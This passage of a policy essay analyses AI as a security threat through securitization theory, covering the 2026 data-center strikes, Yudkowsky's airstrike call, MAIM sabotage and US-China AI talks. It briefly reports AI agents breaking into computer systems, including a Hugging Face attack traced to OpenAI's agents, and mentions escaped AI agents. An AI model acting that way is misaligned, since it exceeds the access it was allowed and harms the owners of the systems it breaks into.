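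Anthropic's own warnings about AI have since been used against it in court. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a brief from a Trump-aligned think tank that urges the court to refuse and cites the company's statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world. When a developer says that this kind of technology could endanger everyone, any government can quote the warning, including one that wants fewer restrictions on the technology.

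The administration opposed the request for rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raises no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a defense secretary who wants to exclude an American AI company under this law will have to show a threat like sabotage, but if the September ruling stands, a reasonable worry that the company's model might refuse a task will be enough.

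## What do the 2026 attacks on data centers show?

No government is known to have attacked a data center to stop the AI inside it, but in 2026 armed forces bombed data centers in the wars in the Gulf and between Russia and Ukraine, and threatened to bomb more. In their reported statements, none of the attackers claimed that an AI project threatened their audience's survival. This suggests that armed forces can attack data centers without first persuading an audience of such a threat.

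### Iran and Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. A drone strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

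AWS spreads each of its regions over separate zones with their own power and cooling, so the others can keep running if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. They damaged buildings and power supplies, and in places the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Three large Emirati banks, the ride-hailing company Careem and two payment firms reported disruptions. In September, AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had restarted elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

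The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS would not comment. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, said the government keeps its classified work in US-only facilities, but contractors' data may have been at the sites. The Guards gave this specific reason for the one site that suffered only indirect damage. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes that damage to debris from a downed drone, so the Guards may have come up with the reason after an unplanned hit.

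On July 21, Iranian media said that the Revolutionary Guards had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so a new strike would have interrupted little.

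### Threats against other companies

In March, a US-Israeli missile hit the digital security center of Sepah Bank in Tehran because of the bank's alleged ties to the Iranian military, according to the Asia Society. Iran made much the same argument about Amazon. Around the start of April, the Guards threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Google and other American firms, accused them of supporting military operations against Iran, and warned their employees to leave their workplaces.

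On April 3, Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video with satellite images of Stargate, a $30 billion data center campus in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes him promising "complete and utter annihilation" for regional companies with American shareholders. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the threat applied only if Donald Trump bombed Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. Iran has not struck the campus.

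The Iranian news agency Tasnim came closest to citing AI as a reason for an attack. After a strike damaged a university's computer center and GPUs, Tasnim reported that Iran had designated the Abu Dhabi AI center a strategic target. It argued that the loss of Iran's own AI facilities would legally justify an attack, according to Financial News (2026). AI influenced the choice of target, but the argument was about reciprocity. Tasnim did not claim that the center was building anything that endangered Iran's survival.

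In October, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had "not yet" put data centers, undersea cables and AI facilities on its list of targets but would destroy many of them if the war resumed. Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure* reports that he valued them at more than $2 trillion. His claim that they were not yet targets is hard to reconcile with the March attack.

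He repeated the threat in a CNN interview published on November 29. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said, and he predicted a crisis worse than the one in 1929. According to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026), experts who spoke to CNN doubted that attacks on data centers could cause such a collapse. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* noted that the United States does not depend on the Gulf for its AI industry and that Gulf states have intercepted Iranian attacks before.

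Rezaei threatened data centers to stop a war, whereas under MAIM a state threatens a rival's data center to stop the work inside it. He needed Americans to value these sites, so calling them a danger to humanity would have weakened his threat. The threat may have had less effect than he hoped on some Americans, who replied on X with the addresses of unpopular data centers near their homes. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* took many of the replies as jokes and connected them to local opposition to data centers in the midterms.

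### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers and telephone networks in September 2026. According to the Russian technology site CNews, Russia's defense ministry said that one site in Kyiv processed military intelligence, another exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defense ministry, and a third carried the secret services' international communications. One attack cut off the internet for 100,000 households, and several television channels temporarily stopped broadcasting. Russia called the campaign a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

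Ukraine answered in October with drone attacks on five Russian sites. The dates come from Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). Most of the other details come from Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026), The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) and KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with taxi, delivery, payment and cloud services.

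| Date | Owner and place | Role | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers | Fire; the whole site shut down |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | One of Russia's largest data centers | Partly out of action; nine people injured in the area |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Housed the third supercomputer | Out of service; about 1,600 electricity customers lost power |
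| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Under construction; due to host Russia's biggest supercomputer | Damage to the building; one person killed in the city |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Served Russia's equivalent of Facebook | Not disclosed |

People across Russia had trouble ordering taxis, paying for things and reaching their data, and some arbitration courts postponed hearings. Services also failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. The founder of a small dating app told Reuters none of its 8,000 users could get in and he could not reach his backup. Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other data centers, but a source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months. Sberbank said its services kept running normally.

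President Volodymyr Zelensky explained the first strike by saying, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion". He called the second a "tit-for-tat response", according to the Reuters report *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Ukraine and Russia had already attacked each other's refineries, power stations, ports and online retailers' warehouses, so data centers were one more kind of economic target.

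Reuters also wrote that the attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. The choice of sites fits this, because the Yandex sites hosted all of the company's supercomputers and the Balakovo center would have hosted a larger one. But these were also some of the most important data centers in Russia, and an attacker who wanted only to disrupt daily life might have chosen the same ones. Balakovo was also meant to serve Sberbank and a government digital platform. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) quotes Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, who called Yandex's centers "an excellent target" because so many services depended on so few buildings.

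Even if Ukraine wanted to slow Russian AI, it would not have needed to claim that Russian AI threatened its survival. That claim would also have been hard to make, since Sberbank estimates that Russian models are up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, and a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at three to five years. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether its supercomputers were damaged.

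### Reasons without an existential claim

Iran and Russia justified most of these strikes by saying that the sites helped the enemy fight. La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026) summarizes Tehran's view that such sites are not purely civilian, since American forces and intelligence agencies use their cloud services. This resembles the test in the laws of war, which allow attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action. Retaliation is a weaker legal justification, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilian objects, though Iran has signed the protocol without ratifying it.

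AI was part of the war Iran was fighting. An April 2026 article in Small Wars Journal describes how the Israeli army had learned to use AI to compile target lists quickly, and links this experience to the use of AI against Iran. An Iranian commander could therefore see American technology firms as weapons suppliers. This view is based on how the enemy uses existing tools, and the same reasoning would apply to an arms factory.

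Officials may also have had fears they did not mention. But securitization depends on a claim that an audience can accept or reject, so public statements are better evidence of it than guesses about motives. These statements support the narrow conclusion that governments can bomb data centers without presenting the AI there as a threat to survival. A strike alone is therefore no evidence that anyone securitized an AI project.

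This is compatible with the theory, which does not require a new securitizing move for every use of force. Ukraine's leaders did not need to persuade parliament that Yandex's computers endangered the nation, because Russia's invasion already did, and most of their audience had long accepted the use of force against Russia. A peacetime attack on a foreign AI project, of the kind Yudkowsky proposed, would have no such prior acceptance.

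### Do these strikes make later ones easier?

Anyone who proposes bombing a data center has to argue that it would work, and the 2026 attacks make that part of the case easier because some sites stayed out of service for months. Even a drone carrying a small explosive charge can do lasting damage. The attacks also show that military planners regard the cloud as a legitimate target, which makes a proposal to bomb a data center sound less strange.

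Of the reasons given for attacking data centers, support for the enemy's war effort is the easiest for other states to reuse, because large cloud companies serve both armies and ordinary customers. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russia could call those servers military targets by the same reasoning Iran used in Bahrain.

But the strikes would also give arguments to opponents of a future attack. They disrupted banks in a third country and services in several of Russia's neighbors. Each attack in the Russian-Ukrainian war became a reason for the next. On December 2, Russian drones hit a data center in Dnipro that, according to the defense ministry, helped Ukraine process intelligence and satellite images. A government that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime would have to explain why its own data centers would be safe.

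The best way to tell the two kinds of attack apart is to ask what would make the attacker stop. Zelensky's explanation implies that Ukraine would have no reason to hit Russian data centers if Russia left Ukraine's alone, and Rezaei's threat lapses if Trump does not resume the war. An attacker who feared the AI itself would still want the project closed after a peace treaty, but would have less reason to hit the site if the owner stopped training, even during the war. Such an attacker would also look for large training clusters and copies of the models, and ignore the telephone exchanges and bank servers that Russia has hit.

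A future case could be harder to classify. If two nuclear powers were already at war, one might bomb the other's largest training site and say both that the site supported the enemy's army and that it was close to producing superintelligence. The second reason might persuade only people already convinced by the first. Evidence that the attacker had demanded the site's closure before the war, or had closed a similar site of its own, would show that the fear of AI mattered.

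### Protecting the sites

Companies responded first by moving data. AWS told customers to move their work out of its damaged Gulf regions, and Yandex arranged for clients to switch to other cloud providers. The attacks also raised doubts about building in the Gulf. According to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, in September OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus and the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for the site. The cost of insuring property in the region had also risen.

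Russia's digital ministry began talks with the military about protecting data centers. A decree that Vladimir Putin issued in August lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. Russian law also requires companies to keep data in the country, which makes backups abroad difficult. Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, predicted that many firms would nevertheless move data out. Ukraine stores data with its allies and is moving its digital infrastructure underground.

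Connor Martin argued in a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that the strikes had exposed a weakness in AI development everywhere. Mint (2026), summarizing his analysis, notes that existing security standards mostly address intruders, not air attacks. Complete protection is difficult, so companies need backups and should spread their work over several sites. Spreading work out helps a bank more than an AI developer, because smaller, scattered facilities cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced models.

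AI developers might therefore be more tempted to build underground, which would undercut the agreement against bunkers that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed for MAIM.

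## What are the costs of the framing, and how can it be limited or reversed?

A developer that moves its computers underground for fear of missiles gives its rivals a new reason to be afraid. Wæver thought securitization often made problems harder to solve in this way. According to E-International Relations, the Copenhagen School held that "security should be seen as a negative", because societies turn to it when they have failed to deal with an issue through normal politics.

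### Why Wæver preferred ordinary politics

Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) traces this preference to Wæver's writing on the Cold War. He wanted dissidents and social movements in Eastern Europe to be able to change their societies without their rulers declaring a security problem. Western talk of détente and human rights helped because it reassured those rulers. Wæver hoped East-West contact would increasingly become purely economic, social or political.

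Securitization also limits who can take part in a decision. A government that has won acceptance for emergency measures can claim a right to keep information from the public. Hansen points out that people may never learn the facts that would persuade them to end the emergency, which makes acceptance "a leap of faith". An AI emergency would have this problem from the start, since most evidence about a foreign training run would be secret.

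Wæver wrote that responsible people would occasionally have to securitize an issue "in order to block the worst". But he rejected any general rule for recognizing such cases, arguing that each situation was unique and that people had to answer for their choices. His position gives little guidance to an official who has to decide whether AI is such a case.

### The case for an emergency

People who expect AI to cause human extinction think it is plainly an exception. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the odds above 10 percent. Biddle (2026) quotes both men in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* as examples of misplaced panic. But if they are right, ordinary politics loses its usual advantage, that people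 can correct their mistakes, because nobody would survive to correct this one.

In *Symposium introduction*, which summarizes her book *The Morality of Security*, Rita Floyd makes a general case that extraordinary measures are sometimes permissible, for example against a highly lethal infectious disease, but only when the threat is real. The criminologist Ian Loader, responding to the book, agrees that critics of securitization have faced too little challenge. Like scholars who study moral panics, they tend to assume that a fear is inflated without showing that it is.

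In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, arguing that computers cannot make the moral and institutional commitments on which human judgment depends. He uses "securitization" more loosely than the Copenhagen School, to mean exaggerating a threat for gain. He notes that AI companies would benefit from safety rules that burden smaller competitors, and that defense contractors would benefit from fear of a Chinese victory.

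Such motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false. Much of the danger would also remain even if Lindsay's argument about judgment is right, because an AI without moral commitments could still break into computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did eight months after his essay appeared.

### Floyd's tests

Floyd adapted her criteria from the just war tradition, a long-standing attempt to limit when and how states fight. Five of the criteria cover the decision to securitize, and three cover how people carry it out.

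| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Just reason | An objective threat, sufficiently probable, to the survival or essential character of the referent object |
| Just referent | A referent object that serves basic human needs |
| Right intention | A sincere aim of protecting that referent object |
| Proportionality of the decision | More expected good than harm, counting only protection from the threat as good |
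| Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful alternatives |
| Proportionality of the measures | Measures aimed only at the threat |
| Necessity | Effective measures that cause the least harm overall |
| Discrimination | Respect for certain human rights |

The judgments that follow apply these criteria to the airstrike call and MAIM, and are not Floyd's own.

The airstrike call depends heavily on just reason. Floyd does not say how probable a threat must be, but she judges whether action is permissible by the evidence available at the time. Hubinger's 10 percent would be a very high chance of everyone dying, but it is an estimate for AI as a whole, and a strike needs evidence about one data center. MAIM is easier to justify in one respect, because a threat to a state's essential character counts even if the state would physically survive. Losing its independence would qualify,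 but falling behind a rival would not.

The airstrike call does better on Floyd's just referent criterion, because Floyd regards human beings as intrinsically valuable. A state qualifies as a just referent only if it meets its own people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. MAIM lets rivals threaten each other on equal terms, whereas Floyd would examine each government separately and might find that only one, or neither, had a right to protect itself this way.

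A coalition that had closed its own large data centers could easily show right intention. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sincerity is harder to judge, because sabotage that protects a state also slows its competitor.

Whether a strike is proportionate depends on the target. Bombing a data center in a country that cannot retaliate might do more good than harm, but bombing one in a nuclear power would be proportionate only if extinction were very likely without the strike. The milder forms of sabotage in MAIM are easier to justify, since corrupting a training run need not kill anyone.

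Both proposals have trouble meeting the chance-of-success criterion. An airstrike might only delay the work, and it would have to be more likely to succeed than cutting off the builder's supply of chips. MIRI's drafts partly allow for this by putting sanctions first, except in emergencies. Sabotage under MAIM would have to be more likely to succeed than the inspections proposed alongside it.

The criteria for conduct rule out the highest step on MAIM's escalation ladder, which includes threats against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's treaty text fits the criteria better because it forbids annexation and regime change. The necessity criterion also requires that the measures harm the referent object less than abandoning the securitization would, so a strike made for humanity's sake could fail this test by starting a nuclear war. To meet the discrimination test, an attacker would have to consider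 the engineers inside the site and perhaps the hospitals and banks that use it.

Neither proposal as a whole meets Floyd's standard. The most defensible measure in either is limited sabotage of a project when good evidence shows that it is dangerous and its owner has refused inspection. Floyd deliberately made the standard strict, and Loader quotes her as saying that there may be no real example of a securitization that meets it.

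Floyd argues that a securitization that meets her criteria is permissible, but becomes a duty only once ordinary politics has failed to remove the threat. Yudkowsky wrote as though governments already had that duty, but they have hardly tried milder measures.

Loader doubts that officials would use the criteria in a crisis, when people are anxious and may deny that they are securitizing anything. This is a reason to apply the criteria now, while neither proposal has been carried out.

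### Secrecy and racing

Critics say that presenting AI as a threat to national survival encourages governments to race and to hide what they are doing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect national securitization to lead states to militarize AI, spend more on it and take less care, and to make agreements harder to reach. Futerman also feared a self-fulfilling race. Much of this is prediction, though recent events offer some support. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened China's access to AI technology days before Xi and Trump met in November 2026, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

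Warnings about losing control of AI don't seem to encourage racing in the same way. Amodei's warnings in 2026 came with a delay to Anthropic's next model. The criticism that threat framing encourages racing therefore fits claims about a rival's AI better than claims about AI itself.

Secrecy is a cost under either claim. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list it among the exceptional measures that a threat to survival can justify. They add that a government might, in an extreme case, introduce mass surveillance to find anyone developing a destructive technology. Secrecy would also defeat MAIM, which depends on rivals seeing enough of each other's work to know when to object.

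### Safety standards and present harms

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that fears of an arms race and of extinction have weakened safety standards for military AI. They compare this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed that a power plant should expose people to no more risk than they accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people, and should aim for far less. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept.

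Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over this decision. These groups invoke China and "speculative 'existential' risks" to justify putting AI into military systems quickly, and they redefine terms such as "safety" and "red-teaming" (testing a system by attacking it) so that weaker checks seem to meet old standards. This could leave the United States with defenses that are easier to compromise.

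This charge is fair to people who say that safety requires America to win, but not to Yudkowsky, who wanted his ban to cover militaries too. Starr worked out his limits during a nuclear arms race, which shows that emergency and ordinary regulation can coexist.

Biddle complains instead that talk of doomsday distracts people from existing dangers. According to a CNN report he cites, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Lindsay also thinks the real dangers are familiar ones, such as officers trusting automated advice too much.

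The ship incident shows that such dangers are serious, but it doesn't show that extinction warnings caused anyone to neglect them. CNN reported the incident at the height of those warnings, and two months later Trump and Xi were discussing human control of military AI.

### Violence by individuals

A claim that everyone is about to die could also lead someone to commit violence on their own. Yudkowsky has called for states to use force under a treaty and does not endorse violence by individuals, and MIRI's drafts likewise allow only governments to act. But a speaker cannot control what an audience concludes, especially if governments seem to ignore the warning.

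Hansen cites Roxanne Lynn Doty's finding that vigilantes on the US-Mexican border had taken security into their own hands long before officials made any securitizing claim. This shows that private groups don't always wait for a government's approval, though it doesn't show that warnings about AI cause violence.

Floyd's criteria do not reserve securitization for states. She left out the just war requirement of legitimate authority because the Copenhagen School allows other actors to securitize. An individual attack on an AI company would still fail her tests because it would violate the victims' rights and could not succeed, as other companies would go on with the work. Yudkowsky's own argument also implies that such an attack could not succeed, since he thinks only a worldwide halt would be enough.

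### Treating AI as a risk to manage

In *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells propose that governments treat AI as a risk instead of a threat. A threat has an identifiable enemy and calls for defense, whereas a risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions. Governments manage risks over the long term and do not expect to eliminate all of them.

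Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both regulatory and militarized approaches to AI in American documents. In Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.32% of the passages they coded concerned regulation and 1.60% concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 3.34% concerned regulation and 10.67% concerned militarization. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this requirement as normal politics, because drug makers and the aviation industry face similar rules.

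Risk management has costs too, because people may come to see insecurity as permanent and start monitoring themselves. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would therefore like AI to move eventually from risk management into conventional politics. They admit that this would require trust between rival governments and rules that keep pace with the technology.

The main objection is that ordinary regulation may be too slow, because safety rules often improve only after accidents. Ordinary rules are also easy to undo, as when Trump revoked Biden's order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede part of this objection. They think governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

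But the emergency route has not been faster. More than three years after Yudkowsky's article, no government has adopted his plan. Regulators can also act quickly under ordinary law if a legislature gives them the necessary powers in advance. A nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down at once, and an AI regulator could have similar powers to stop a training run when a test gives a dangerous result. The regulator has no power over laboratories abroad, which are a harder problem.

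### Four ways out of emergency mode

Hansen found that scholars used "desecuritization" for four different processes. The first is change through stabilization, in which rivals remain in conflict but recognize each other's position and stop treating every move as a threat, as they did during détente. Warnings between rival powers about AI accidents would have a similar effect. But critics have called stabilization conservative, with reason, since the emergency Yudkowsky describes would remain if both powers felt secure enough to keep building superintelligence.

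In replacement, one threat takes another's place. Turkey improved its relations with Syria and Iran while it began to treat northern Iraq as a danger. Something similar may be happening in Washington, where agencies are organizing against foreign theft of American AI, but fear of the AI itself has not led to emergency measures. A more useful replacement would be for Washington and Beijing to fear escaped AI agents more than each other. Some theorists believe that a community always needs an enemy. If they are right, replacement is the best anyone can hope for.

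Rearticulation removes the grievance behind the fear. Denmark and Germany fought over their border in the nineteenth century, but a referendum in 1920 and later protection for minorities made the border an ordinary matter. For AI, the equivalent would be a reliable way to control superintelligence, or inspections good enough to show that nobody was building it. Hansen warns that politicians can still revive a conflict that seemed to be over.

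The last process, silencing, makes an issue disappear without solving it. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid programs treated female fighters as victims or camp followers, so these women missed the funding that male fighters received. Trump's order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" could similarly silence warnings by taking away the word people use for the danger.

Announcing the end of an emergency is also awkward. Floyd wants governments to declare publicly that it is over, but Hansen points out that saying "this is no longer a threat" still uses the language of security. An agreed limit and an inspection could avoid this problem. If inspectors reported that a data center was below the limit, other governments could treat it as a business without declaring anything about threats. This would work best if crossing the limit led to an inspection. MIRI's website draft instead presumes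 that anyone who trains above its limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

### The US-China incident channel

The closest thing to a stabilizing measure so far is the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. American officials announced plans for it before a two-day summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said it would cover both risks and benefits (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

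In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The two governments also planned to compare how they test advanced models before release. Separately, their defense officials held the first meeting of a crisis communication working group on November 2–3, though UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* mentions no specific agreements.

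Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Both promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. That day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that they still had to settle the channel's details. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks, while Trump told the wider gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology.

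The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi expressing a broader wish that AI remain under human control. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

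The channel could help most if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government could now assure the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. A warning through the channel would let the two governments handle the break-in as an accident, which would be desecuritization in practice.

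But a government can warn others only if it knows what has happened, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the agreement would define an "incident" and specify who would answer the line. Governments can also stop answering, as Beijing did when it suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Contacts remained limited even after the two sides agreed to restore the hotline.

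None of this limits what either country may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Would a treaty end the emergency?

If governments agreed on a treaty like MIRI's, it might end the emergency among its members. Members would accept inspections as routine and settle disputes by agreed procedures. Force against a member that cheated would enforce a rule that member had accepted, so it would no longer be an emergency measure in the theory's sense.

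For non-member countries, the emergency would become permanent, because they would live under a threat of attack that members would have no obvious date for lifting. Hansen notes that securitization is especially hard to reverse once it is part of an institution's routine, since nobody has to justify it in public any more. An inspectorate with strike plans could therefore continue after the fear that led to its creation had faded.

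The UN Security Council approves force case by case. Under MIRI's drafts, a council only reviews what a member has already decided, so no outside audience has to accept the claim that a project is an existential threat before the attack. Requiring approval beforehand would restore that check, though it could be too slow if a project were close to success.

The members could also give the power to use force an expiry date, so that their legislatures had to vote to renew it. Each vote would let an audience withdraw its acceptance and would require governments to present their evidence again. Floyd says securitization must end once the threat is gone, so the treaty should also specify who decides that superintelligence has become safe to build. The two countries on MIRI's proposed council might prefer to keep others out even then.

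Floyd also asks governments that end an emergency to repair the damage, so that the emergency does not recur. A country that had closed its data centers under threat would need a share in whatever the members later learned to build safely, or it would have good reason to resume its AI work in secret.
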